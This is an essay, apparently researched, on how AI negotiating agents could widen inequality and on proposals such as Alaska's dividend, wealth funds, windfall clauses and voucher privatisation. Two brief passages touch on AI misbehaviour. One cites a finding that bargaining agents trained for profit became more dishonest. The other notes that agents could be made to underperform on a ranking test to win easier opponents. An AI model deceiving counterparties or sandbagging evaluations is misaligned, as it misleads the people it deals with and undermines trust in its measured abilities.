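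When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both roles, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, DeepSeek-R1 got 17.4% off, and the seller took in 14% less. Weak buyers lost less, paying DeepSeek-R1 between 1% and 2% more than the baseline. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better prices in both roles.

Weak buyers lost so little partly because the market had list prices. A buyer who would otherwise have got 6% off can lose only about 6% before it is paying the list price. The small loss may seem reassuring because people buy far more often than they sell, but most adults' largest deal is the sale of their own labour, and wages have no list price.

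### How wealth could feed on itself

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps in the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability means being able to use an agent at all, which takes money, an internet connection, some skill and software that works in one's own language. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability and access to tools and data. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. A landlord with a thousand agents could watch every listing in the city at once, even if each was no cleverer than a tenant's. In Project Deal everyone had exactly one agent, so only quality varied.

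These gaps could create a loop in which wealthier parties buy better or more agents, get better deals through them, and use the proceeds to buy still better agents. Sharp and colleagues also describe a similar loop in which firms with exclusive data can build more capable agents, which attract more users, who generate more data.

The loop can start even when everybody can afford the better agent. Suppose it costs an extra $240 a year and improves prices by 5%. It then pays for itself only for someone who negotiates over more than $4,800 a year, because

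0.05 × 4,800 = 240

A tenant who haggles over $3,000 worth of furniture and repairs would lose $90 by buying the stronger agent, while a property company that negotiates over $3 million would gain nearly $150,000. But the loop continues only if the company can turn that money into a further advantage over the tenant.

### Would a good enough agent break the loop?

If a cheap agent could do everything that matters in a negotiation, extra spending would be wasted and the loop would stop. Some evidence points that way. Many of the losses in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues came from basic mistakes that a competent agent avoids however clever its opponent is. One small Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, against less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and some buyer agents revealed their budgets and then paid more than the list price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a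 study of bargaining in supply chains, identifies a capability threshold and concludes that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily get more for its user. In that study, greater capability led to more balanced deals.

Haiku, however, was already competent. It closed plenty of deals that people considered fair, but it still lost money to Opus. In Project Deal, the price effects of having an Opus seller and an Opus buyer also nearly cancel out. If two Haiku agents would settle on $20, the estimates imply a price of $22.68 with only an Opus seller, $17.55 with only an Opus buyer and $20.23 when both sides have Opus. On price, an upgrade mostly takes money from the other side, and once everyone has upgraded, they are almost back where they started. As in an arms race, anyone who doesn't upgrade when others do is worse off.

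How much a stronger agent can gain depends on the other side's alternatives. If six shops sell the same lamp, no agent can push the price far above what the others charge, but if a town has only one landlord, the range of possible rents is much wider. The relative quality of agents therefore probably matters most where one side already has few choices.

Money also has to buy something that keeps improving the results. When the two Claude models were new, Opus cost developers five times as much as Haiku for the same amount of text, but a short negotiation over a bicycle would have cost cents with either, so few people would be priced out of the better agent. A lasting advantage would have to come from something costlier, such as exclusive data, specialised training or thousands of agents working at once. Sharp and colleagues note that even adding agents can bring sharply diminishing returns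 when they are much alike.

The simulations also showed a small effect in the other direction. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with the tightest budgets. A rich user can fix this by giving her agent a lower limit.

These experiments show that a better agent can win money, but none of them let the winners spend it on better agents, so the loop is a reasonable worry that has not yet been tested. Anthropic could test whether the advantage compounds by repeating Project Deal over many rounds and letting people buy upgrades with what their agents had earned.

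### Remedies, including matching agents by capability

An agent is useless on a platform that blocks it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how online platforms block or slow down their users' agents, often in secret. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Pattison and colleagues want a presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may send an agent, with restrictions only where there is a concrete risk of harm. But platforms have a legitimate complaint about cost, since some report that an agent answering one request may create twenty times as much traffic as a human visitor.

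Krier's publicly funded baseline agent resembles the "universal basic agency" that Sharp and colleagues discuss, which would treat access to a sufficiently good agent as a matter of justice. They warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Deciding what counts as sufficiently good is a harder problem. A government choosing a public agent in 2023 might well have picked GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator of the nine models Zhu and colleagues tested two years later. If relative quality matters, the public agent has to improve as fast as the best private ones.

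Limiting stronger agents is no easier. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, and that redistributing computing power could leave too little for large projects that benefit everyone. The law is also poorly suited to harms that build up through many small disadvantages, because people won't sue over $2.45 or complain about a loss they don't know about. As Anthropic did, a regulator could instead rerun a sample of negotiations with a stronger agent in place of the weaker one and publish the difference in price.

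Rules of conduct would restrict how agents use their greater capability without narrowing the capability gap. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other party. Such rules might remove part of the advantage gained by paying for a stronger agent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that bargaining agents trained for financial gain got better deals but also became more dishonest.

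Another possibility is to match agents of similar capability, as boxing matches fighters by weight. This would have been simple in Project Deal, where Haiku agents could have traded only with other Haiku agents and nobody would have lost money to a stronger model. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to rank the agents, and there is no single ranking. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale in the simulations but closed too few deals to do well overall, and the Camry experiment suggests that the same model can be strong or weak depending on who instructs it. Owners would also have a reason to make their agents perform badly on the ranking test to get easier opponents.

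Matching could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If poorer people have weaker agents, they would trade mostly with one another, with fewer goods on offer and fewer bidders for their own. In many important deals, people also can't choose the other party. A tenant can't swap her landlord for one with a weaker agent, so a matching rule would have to either make the landlord use a weaker model or give the tenant access to his. Someone would then have to check what he runs on his own computers, and for how long. Even a perfect match would remove only the difference in skill, and in the yard-sale model luck alone concentrates wealth even when traders are equally skilled.

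## Alaska's dividend and the proposals for a public stake in AI

Alaska has paid almost all its residents a regular income from shared property since 1982, and many people who want to share the wealth from AI cite it as a precedent. Such an income can give people something to live on if negotiations fail, which even a perfectly matched agent can't do.

### How Alaska pays everyone the same amount

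The state of Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and the companies that drill there pay it royalties. In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of these royalties, along with some other mineral income, goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. The fund holds shares, bonds and property around the world. A state corporation manages it, and the governor appoints the corporation's six trustees.

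Under a formula in state law, the state pays the dividend from the fund's realised earnings. It adds up five years of earnings, takes 21%, and divides half of that equally among eligible residents, including children. If the fund earned $20 billion in five years, 21% would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be $3,500 each.

Alaska's original plan, a 1980 law, would have paid residents $50 for every year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959, so the longest-standing residents would have received about twenty times as much as a newcomer. The US Supreme Court struck this plan down. The first dividend, which MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking* dates to 1982, was $1,000 for everyone.

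In 2025 the fund was worth a little over $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident. The dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. Alaskans cannot sell their part of the fund, borrow against it or leave it to their children, and their payments stop if they move to another state.

Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 people out of poverty each year, about 2% to 3% of the population. To see whether it discourages work, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people worked less, but that extra spending from the dividend created local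 jobs. Because the payment is only one or two thousand dollars, these findings can't show what people would do if they received enough to live on, or what would happen if employers no longer needed them.

### The 2016 veto

Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so when oil prices collapsed the state had a budget gap of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, and a family of four lost more than $4,100, whatever its income.

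A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) because the state constitution forbids most earmarking of revenue. The legislature therefore has to approve the money for dividends every year, and the governor can veto it. The 1976 amendment protects the fund's principal but not the payments.

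Since then politicians have set the dividend each year. A 2018 law lets them draw a fixed percentage of the fund's value, now 5%, to pay for both dividends and government services. For a fund of $80 billion that is $4 billion, and 600,000 dividends of $1,000 use only $600 million of it. The old formula would have paid each recipient well over $3,000 in 2025. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature wouldn't fund it. In 2017 the state senate had rejected an income tax, which would have put more of the burden on high earners.

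Alaskans therefore have an equal income from the fund but very little individual control over it. Ben, who lives on his own assets, would keep his income unless somebody took those assets or they did badly. An Alaskan's dividend can halve because of a budget negotiation she has no part in. Her vote gives her some influence. In an advisory referendum in 1999, about 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to balance the budget, and politicians left the dividend alone for another 17 years. It is also hard to say that anyone dominated Alaskans in 2016, since their elected governor cut the dividend to keep schools and police running. But they relied on politics to protect their income, and the poorest had the most to lose from a cut.

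### Altman's American Equity Fund

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they would give people over capital in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI and robots that could take over most jobs. Philanthropy gives people no control. Under a basic income, people influence capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate its owners. With a public wealth fund, the state can also act as a shareholder, and it still receives its dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens shares of their own, which may carry votes. At the far end of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine a switch attached to each person's share of the machinery, which would let people shut it down much as workers now go on strike.

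Sam Altman's American Equity Fund falls between a wealth fund and basic capital. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that companies above a certain size give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would distribute both equally among all adult citizens.

Altman started from American companies worth about $50 trillion and private land worth about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the new tax would lower their value by 15%. With 250 million adults, the yearly payment would be

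($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 ÷ 250 million = $13,600

which Altman rounds to about $13,500. Roughly $8,500 of this would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash. That is several times what Alaska has ever paid, and it doesn't depend on AI companies in particular becoming enormously valuable, although Altman expected AI to drive much of the growth.

The levy would also gradually change who owns companies. If a firm's owners give up 2.5% of their shares each year, they still hold about 78% of it after ten years but less than half after 28. Altman wanted to stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, so that everyone would still receive next year's $13,500. But people could sell shares they had already received to rich investors, as happened when Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers. Ownership would then become concentrated again, even though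 everyone still received the same payment each year.

### The windfall clause

Unlike Altman's fund, which needs a tax law, the windfall clause needs only a company's signature. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set it out in a 2020 report. An AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, measured as a share of world output. Signing costs little today because the company will probably never have to pay, and it would owe money only if it had become richer than any firm in history.

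The report illustrates this with a schedule that works like income tax brackets. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion and the company makes $2 trillion, it owes $9 billion on the second bracket and $200 billion on the third, or about $26 for each of 8 billion people. If it makes $20 trillion, it owes about $6.8 trillion, or $850 each. Such a clause would therefore do very little to balance power until a single company earned a large part of the world's income. Someone would then have to enforce the clause against that company.

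OpenAI once had something similar. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap in a restructuring that gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. This may turn out to be a good trade for the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, but the public, which the cap was supposed to benefit, had no vote on it.

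### Laws, bills and ideas since 2025

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, it left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund. Anthropic lists wealth funds that give citizens stakes in AI revenues among ideas for faster-moving scenarios, without necessarily endorsing them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests studying public funds modelled on those of Alaska and Norway. None of these ideas obliges a company to contribute anything.

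Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and introduced a bill. The largest American AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If the fund paid out 5% of $7 trillion each year, about 340 million people would each receive just over $1,000, close to Alaska's latest dividend. The tax would apply to leading AI firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which expresses doubt that the bill will pass.

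Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the federal government won't. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if AI stocks fell by half, the fund and its 5% payments would fall by half too.

President Trump has also shown interest. Prospect reports that in June 2026 he planned to meet AI executives about "giving back something to the public". In 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. The government also bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel that year, but that stake pays citizens no dividend. A 2025 law does create small personal stakes in the wider economy. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and the child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18.

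Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to compare the options systematically. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies, judging agency and democratic empowerment separately from welfare. A related paper with the same title uses an automated, multi-agent method to evaluate 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. For example, the government might guarantee $12,000 and withdraw 40 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone earning $10,000 would then receive $8,000, and payments would end at $30,000. The reliability of the paper's ranking depends on its judgements about policies that no country has tried in those scenarios.

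A negative income tax would protect people from poverty without giving them any capital. Its guarantee would also have to rise with the economy. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment quickly becomes irrelevant when output grows fast, and suggest indexing it to total output or capital. If output grew by 10% a year, a payment that stayed at $12,000 would shrink by 85% relative to the economy in 20 years. A fund that always paid out a fixed percentage of its value would keep up better, as long as politicians left the percentage alone.

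### Taxing robots, computing power or people's spending

All these schemes need a source of money or shares. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares the sources at different stages of automation. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, but as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the maximum revenue from wage taxes falls towards zero as a share of output. In the paper's "post-labour" stage, human work has lost most of its value but people still do most of the consuming. In a later stage, autonomous AI systems also consume a growing share of output.

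| Policy | When Korinek and Lockwood think it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth funds and windfall clauses | Now, as preparation | They share AI's gains without discouraging ordinary investment |
| Taxes on tokens and robot services that consumers buy | Post-labour stage | They work like a tax on spending |
| Taxes on computing power and robots | Once AI systems absorb much of output | Earlier, they would discourage investment |

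AI models process text in chunks called tokens, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Suppose a bakery and a student each buy a million tokens. The bakery uses them to plan deliveries, so taxing them raises the cost of making bread. The student uses them for piano lessons, which are the end product. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only the student's tokens, through the sales and value-added taxes that many countries already have.

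A tax on a data centre's computers would fall on both the bakery and the student, and it might also stop the data centre from being built. If investors need a 5% return and expect 6%, a yearly tax of 2% of the centre's value would leave them with 4%, too little to justify building it. A tax on profits above what investors need, which economists call rents, doesn't discourage investment. Land is the classic example because its owners can't respond to a tax by producing less of it. The land half of Altman's levy does well by this standard, but the company half does worse because it would take the same 2.5% from a firm with ordinary returns as from a monopoly.

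The wealth fund's advantage in the table also depends on how the fund gets its shares. Buying them at the market price doesn't harm companies, but a government already in debt has to borrow or raise taxes to pay for them. Taking half the stock once, as Sanders proposes, can't discourage investments that people have already made, but investors would wonder whether Congress might do it again. Korinek and Lockwood see funds largely as insurance, since the funds' shares would be worth most in a future where wages had collapsed.

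*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that lay off one another's customers as they automate, favours a tax on automation instead, partly because a tax on capital income doesn't change firms' decisions in the model. The two papers are compatible because the taxes have different purposes. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise money with as little effect on behaviour as possible, and they explicitly leave aside taxes meant to change it. The automation tax is meant to make firms automate less.

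For the later stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a stock of fish. If people take too much now, less will be left to grow. In a simple version of their problem, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value a benefit for each year they must wait. Economists commonly put the discount rate at around 4%.

A short calculation shows where such a result can come from. Suppose the capital starts at K and grows at rate g before tax, and people take a share τ of it each year. They then consume τKe^((g − τ)t) in year t. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption and they discount the future at rate ρ, their total satisfaction is

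(ln τ + ln K)/ρ + (g − τ)/ρ²

A higher τ increases the first term but reduces the second. The total is highest when 1/(τρ) = 1/ρ², so the best tax rate is τ = ρ, whatever the growth rate. With capital of 1,000 growing at 20% a year, a 20% tax brings in 200 every year. A 4% tax brings in only 40 at first, but after about ten years it brings in more per year than the 20% tax. Patient people would therefore set a low tax and become very rich, if they could still collect it from systems that produced most of the economy's value. Whether taxes on capital can prevent ownership from concentrating is a separate dispute.

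### Who would control the shares?

A public fund large enough to matter would also be a powerful shareholder. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If all shares carried equal votes, half the stock would be enough to block any ordinary shareholder decision. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this concern, which applies whichever party picks the commissioners. They would also have mixed motives, since they are supposed to block harmful decisions by companies whose profits pay everyone's dividend.

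Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objects that the government can't be trusted to look after capital, citing $1.48 trillion of debt in state and local pension plans and the coming shortfall in Social Security. These problems come partly from promising too much. A pension plan owes people a set amount even if it hasn't saved enough, while a fund that pays out only part of its earnings can't run up the same kind of debt. Alaska's fund has kept its principal through several budget crises. Still, pension deficits show how readily politicians put off costs, and Alaska's politicians used the fund's earnings as soon as they needed them.

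In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Trammell and Ho give a more specific reason to prefer a fund in some cases. Millions of small shareholders rarely act together, so a democratically run fund that used its votes could give citizens more influence over companies than individually owned shares would.

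Some rules could limit the managers' power. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. A fund could also own non-voting shares, which would give the commissioners no votes to misuse but leave company founders in charge. Letting each citizen direct the votes attached to an equal part of the fund might be a better compromise. Few people would want to study thousands of company resolutions, but their AI agents could do it for them. A central office would still pay the dividend, and someone there could stop it.

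### Would the payments continue?

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall (2026) argues that AI companies can't design a new social contract on the public's behalf. Powerful people, he argues, have usually conceded such contracts under pressure. Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal amid sit-down strikes and mass movements that demanded something more radical. Offers from AI companies have no comparable movement behind them and so lack what Hall calls "a coalition to enforce them". He compares them to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. A company could therefore take back its offer once keeping it became expensive, as OpenAI's profit cap illustrates.

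Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes part of this point, stating that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response". But a law has the same weakness if the people it benefits lose their influence. States that depend on oil income often pay their citizens generously while giving them little say in government, and an AI dividend could work the same way.

Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country supports many people whose work has little market value, including disabled people and especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep funding this support because anyone who evades tax faces punishment by a legal system that the other taxpayers fund. This is evidence that transfers can continue after their recipients stop being economically useful. But most workers have ageing parents and expect to draw a pension themselves, so a large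 and powerful group has a personal interest in the payments. The owners of fully automated companies might have no such interest in anyone else's dividend.

Hall suggests agreeing now on rules that take effect only if needed. AI companies could commit to sharing profits and compensating people if measured unemployment reached a certain level. They might accept this more readily than an immediate tax, especially if they doubt that mass unemployment will happen. Hall is also unsure that it will, and wants the companies to focus on publishing data about AI's effects so that the people affected can negotiate the main bargain themselves.

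That would work best if job losses came gradually, because most people could still strike during the bargaining. If machines replaced most workers within a few years, those workers would start negotiating after losing their main leverage. It would then matter much more that the rule was automatic and hard to repeal. Alaska's dividend formula was automatic, but it was an ordinary law. The rule protecting the fund's principal is in the state constitution, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and a popular vote.

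## Russia's privatisation vouchers, equal shares that could be sold

If Alaskans each owned their part of the fund outright, no governor could halve their income from it with a veto. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia tried something close to this on a much larger scale. The government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a piece of state-owned industry, which they could use as they liked or sell. Within a few years, managers and a small group of businessmen controlled many of the best companies.

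### What a voucher could buy

Russians of any age could collect one voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, at the state savings bank for 25 roubles, or about five US cents. The government handed out 148 million of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Selling of the State* (1994). Holders could bid for shares at an auction, buy into the firm where they worked, swap the voucher for shares in a private investment fund, put it towards housing or sell it for cash.

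The vouchers were equal, but the public could bid for only a small part of each firm. *Russia* (Lieberman and Nellis, 1995), a World Bank volume whose contributors had worked on the programme, reports that before a large firm went to auction, its workers voted on which package of shares they and the managers would get. One package gave workers 25% of the firm in free, non-voting shares and let workers and managers buy up to 15% more on easy terms. Another let them buy 51%, in voting shares, for 1.7 times the firm's book value in July 1992. Inflation above 1,000% a year soon made those shares almost free. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) reports that 78% of firms chose the 51% package. Almost none chose a third package, which favoured managers who promised to keep the firm solvent.

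The auctions then sold an average of 21% of each firm, and the state kept most of the rest. A man who worked for an oil company could therefore use his voucher to buy its shares cheaply, while his sister, a teacher, had to bid against everyone else for what was left. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, about 500 funds collected 23% of all vouchers but got less than 6% of the shares, because they had to pay auction prices.

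Boycko and colleagues, who helped shape the programme, defend these concessions as necessary for it to go ahead. Lobbies for managers and workers controlled parliament and could have blocked it.

### Who sold, and for how much

Russia's first privatisation law, from 1991, would have given people vouchers that they couldn't trade. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, made them tradable. The reformers thought that a black market would appear anyway, and that poor people should be free to sell their vouchers and buy things they needed. They also wanted investors to build up stakes large enough to put pressure on managers.

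| Date | Price of a voucher in roubles | Rough value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 1992 | 9,200 | 30 |
| 22 March 1993 | 3,950 | 6 |
| End of June 1993 | just over 10,000 | 10 |
| Early November 1993 | 27,000 | 23 |
| 25 March 1994 | nearly 50,000 | 28 |
| 1 June 1994 | 20,000 | 10 |

The November price comes from Boycko and colleagues, and the others come from The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*. Someone who sold in March 1993 got about a fifth of what the voucher would have sold for a year later. But holding on was also risky, since anyone who waited from March to June 1994 lost nearly two-thirds of the voucher's value.

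In a June 1994 poll, 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 46% had invested them, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* attributes the sales to a lack of faith in the scheme. The figures don't show whether poorer people sold more often, but they probably did, because someone short of food can't wait years for a dividend.

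The shares were very cheap. Boycko and colleagues calculated that, at the auction prices of early 1993, all of Russian industry was worth about $5 billion. If the government had divided all of it equally, each voucher holder would have received shares worth $34. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 workers and a large amount of land in Moscow, was valued at $16 million. Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per worker, compared with $100,000 in the United States.

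Boycko and colleagues think outdated equipment and low Russian incomes could explain a tenfold gap but not a thousandfold one. Their main explanation is that buyers expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99% of the value before outside shareholders received any.

That also helps explain where the shares went. A share in a factory was worth little to a pensioner in another town but a lot to the factory's director, who could sell its output cheaply to his own company. Even if both knew exactly what the factory owned, the pensioner would have been better off selling him her share.

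### How managers kept control

Often they didn't both know. The managers of one Moscow hotel disguised its name at auction, apparently hoping to buy more of the shares themselves cheaply. It didn't work, and the hotel became one of the most valuable companies sold that spring. Professional investors struggled too. Mikhail Kharshan, head of the First Voucher Fund, which had about 4.5 million shareholders, told The Moscow Times (*Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle*) that with a time machine he would have bought nothing until May 1994, when oil companies came up for sale.

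The funds should have solved the problem that a million people with one share each can't supervise a director. But at first, no fund could legally own more than 10% of a firm. Many firms paid no dividends, so some funds covered their running costs by selling the vouchers people had given them, until the government banned this in May 1993. Other funds had no licence, and their directors disappeared with the money.

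Managers also made it hard for anyone else to buy control. In a survey described in *Sellers of Shares to Voucher Funds*, 43.5% of funds said managers stopped workers from selling their shares, and 27.8% had trouble getting managers to record a purchase in the firm's register. Many managers persuaded workers to let management vote the workers' shares.

In a small 1993 survey, managers and workers together owned about 70% of the average privatised firm (managers alone owned 17%), and outsiders owned 14%. By 1996, according to *Kremlin Capitalism*, a book by Joseph Blasi, Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse, managers and workers still owned nearly 60% and outsiders about a third. Formally, this was one of the largest transfers of property to workers in history, but most workers gained little say in how their firms were run.

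### The loans-for-shares auctions

Russia's oligarchs, whom many people associate with the vouchers, made their best-known deals through a separate programme. In 1995 the government borrowed about $800 million from businessmen and company managers, with shares in 12 large firms as security. When it failed to repay the loans, the lenders auctioned the shares, usually to themselves. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but finds that the scheme explains only a small part of the rise in wealth inequality.

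The stakes made up 8% to 10% of the stock market's value, or at most $1.9 billion. The government gave voucher holders shares in Gazprom, the gas company, that were worth more than that. Others also got bigger discounts than the oligarchs. The buyers of Yukos, an oil company, paid about 45% less than the market price, while the Soviet-era managers of LUKoil paid 89% less for a stake in their own company.

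The 8% to 10% figure understates the effect on control. A 45% stake was enough to run Yukos, and over the next three years the auction winners tried hard to squeeze out the remaining small shareholders. They also bought shares elsewhere, so the later concentration can't be divided precisely between the two programmes. But the voucher programme moved far more property and had left most privatised firms under their managers' control before the first loan auction.

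### What the Czechs did differently

In Czechoslovakia, a voucher booklet cost about $35, roughly a week's average wage. People used the points in it to bid for shares in one national auction, and managers and workers got no special discounts. Nobody could legally sell the vouchers for cash. The first wave transferred 1,491 firms.

In a survey reported in *Participation in Voucher Privatization*, about 84% of eligible Czechs had joined each wave, and 57% of first-wave participants had handed all their voucher points to investment funds. Czech funds could own up to 20% of a firm, twice the original Russian limit, so they had a better chance of disciplining managers.

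Nobody disciplined the funds. Large banks owned the main fund management companies and also lent to firms that the funds partly owned. Several funds promised people ten times their money. Viktor Kožený, one of their founders, moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him in his absence of defrauding his investors. Many insiders emptied companies and funds of their assets, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling".

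The huge allotments to managers and workers, at prices that inflation had made trivial, therefore came from Russian politics and conditions. Small shareholders were weak in both countries, so their weakness is harder to attribute to the circumstances of either one. The Czech ban on selling vouchers only postponed sales, and by the time of the survey, 47% of participants had sold at least some of their shares.

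### Roemer's coupons, which nobody can sell for cash

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the American economist John Roemer proposed a permanent ban on selling shares in large companies for money. Every citizen would receive the same number of coupons on becoming an adult, and people could buy these shares only with coupons. They could exchange their shares for coupons or other shares, and would receive dividends in ordinary money to spend as they pleased. When they died, their coupons and shares would return to the state, which would issue new coupons to the next generation.

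Suppose Ana gets 1,000 coupons and buys ten shares in a bakery chain at 100 coupons each. If each share pays 30 a year in cash, she receives 300. If the share price rises to 150 coupons, she can sell her shares for 1,500 coupons and buy shares in a shipping company. A billionaire can't buy her shares with cash, however badly she needs the money. Skill and luck would still make people's holdings unequal, but only for one lifetime.

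Roemer also worried about what large shareholders would do with their power. Suppose a polluting process adds 100 million to profits in a country of 100 million adults. If everyone owns an equal share, each adult gains 1. Someone who owns a tenth of the shares gains 10 million but breathes the same smoke as everyone else, so he has a much stronger reason to lobby against clean-air laws.

The most obvious drawback of the ban is that Ana can't sell her shares to pay for an operation or start a business, as Ben can with his assets. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, because regulators would have to close two loopholes. A company could sell its machines and pay out the proceeds as dividends, and people who wanted cash would rush to buy its shares. A rich man could also lend Ana money in return for her next twenty years of dividends.

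Managers would also need supervision. No investor could use a private fortune to take over a company, so Roemer assigned supervision to banks, most of them public, each responsible for a group of firms. Companies would raise capital by selling new shares for coupons and exchanging the coupons for cash at the treasury. Both arrangements would give officials a lot of influence over business, which a government could use to help its friends.

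The Russian evidence suggests that this drawback is substantial. Seven investors were able to buy 28% of ZIL at auction because vouchers were tradable. Boycko and colleagues saw such large outside shareholders as one of the few checks on managers. Treisman found that firms under the oligarchs later did much better than comparable firms that had stayed with the state or gone to their old managers. Cash sales can therefore raise output while concentrating ownership. That trade-off might be acceptable in an economy where most people live on wages. If machines do nearly all the work, people who sell their shares have no wages to fall back on, so the case for banning sales is stronger. No country has tried Roemer's scheme, so we don't know how large its drawbacks would be.

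### Trump accounts

The American accounts for newborns, known as Trump accounts, lock the money in only until January of the year the child turns 18. After that, the rules for ordinary retirement accounts generally apply. The owner can take the money out for any purpose, but usually owes income tax on the growth. Withdrawals before age 59½ usually also incur a 10% penalty, with exceptions for uses such as university fees and a first home.

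By October 2026 there were nearly 70 million Trump Accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026), but the Treasury had opened more than 60 million of them automatically. A parent must still claim the account and separately request the Treasury's $1,000 for an eligible child. The programme reported more than $9 billion in November, including pledges. Actual deposits were $2.2 billion in early October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts*. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each for 25 million children, but *Family and Friends Have Put More Than $1 Billion Into Trump Accounts* (Victoria, 2026) reports that families had yet to claim over 90% of the Dell deposits.

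The lock prevents a poor family from selling before the child turns 18. At that age she may need rent more than a pension, and the penalty will discourage her from selling but won't prevent it. The accounts deal better with the advantage of insiders, because the money generally has to go into funds that track an index of mainly American companies, so nobody can talk a parent into buying shares in one worthless firm.

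Unlike the Russian vouchers, the accounts can be unequal from the start, because relatives and employers can add up to $5,000 a year between them. At a 7% return, the $1,000 alone grows to about $3,380 in 18 years. If they add $5,000 at the end of every year, the account reaches about $173,000, roughly fifty times as much.

The rules don't help scattered owners control managers. Scripps News' *'Trump accounts' will bring financial literacy for millions, Treasury Secretary says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent looked forward to children walking into McDonald's and knowing that they own a piece of it. The companies that run index funds normally cast the shareholder votes, so the children will have no say in how McDonald's treats its staff.

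## The yard-sale model, in which fair trades between equals produce concentration

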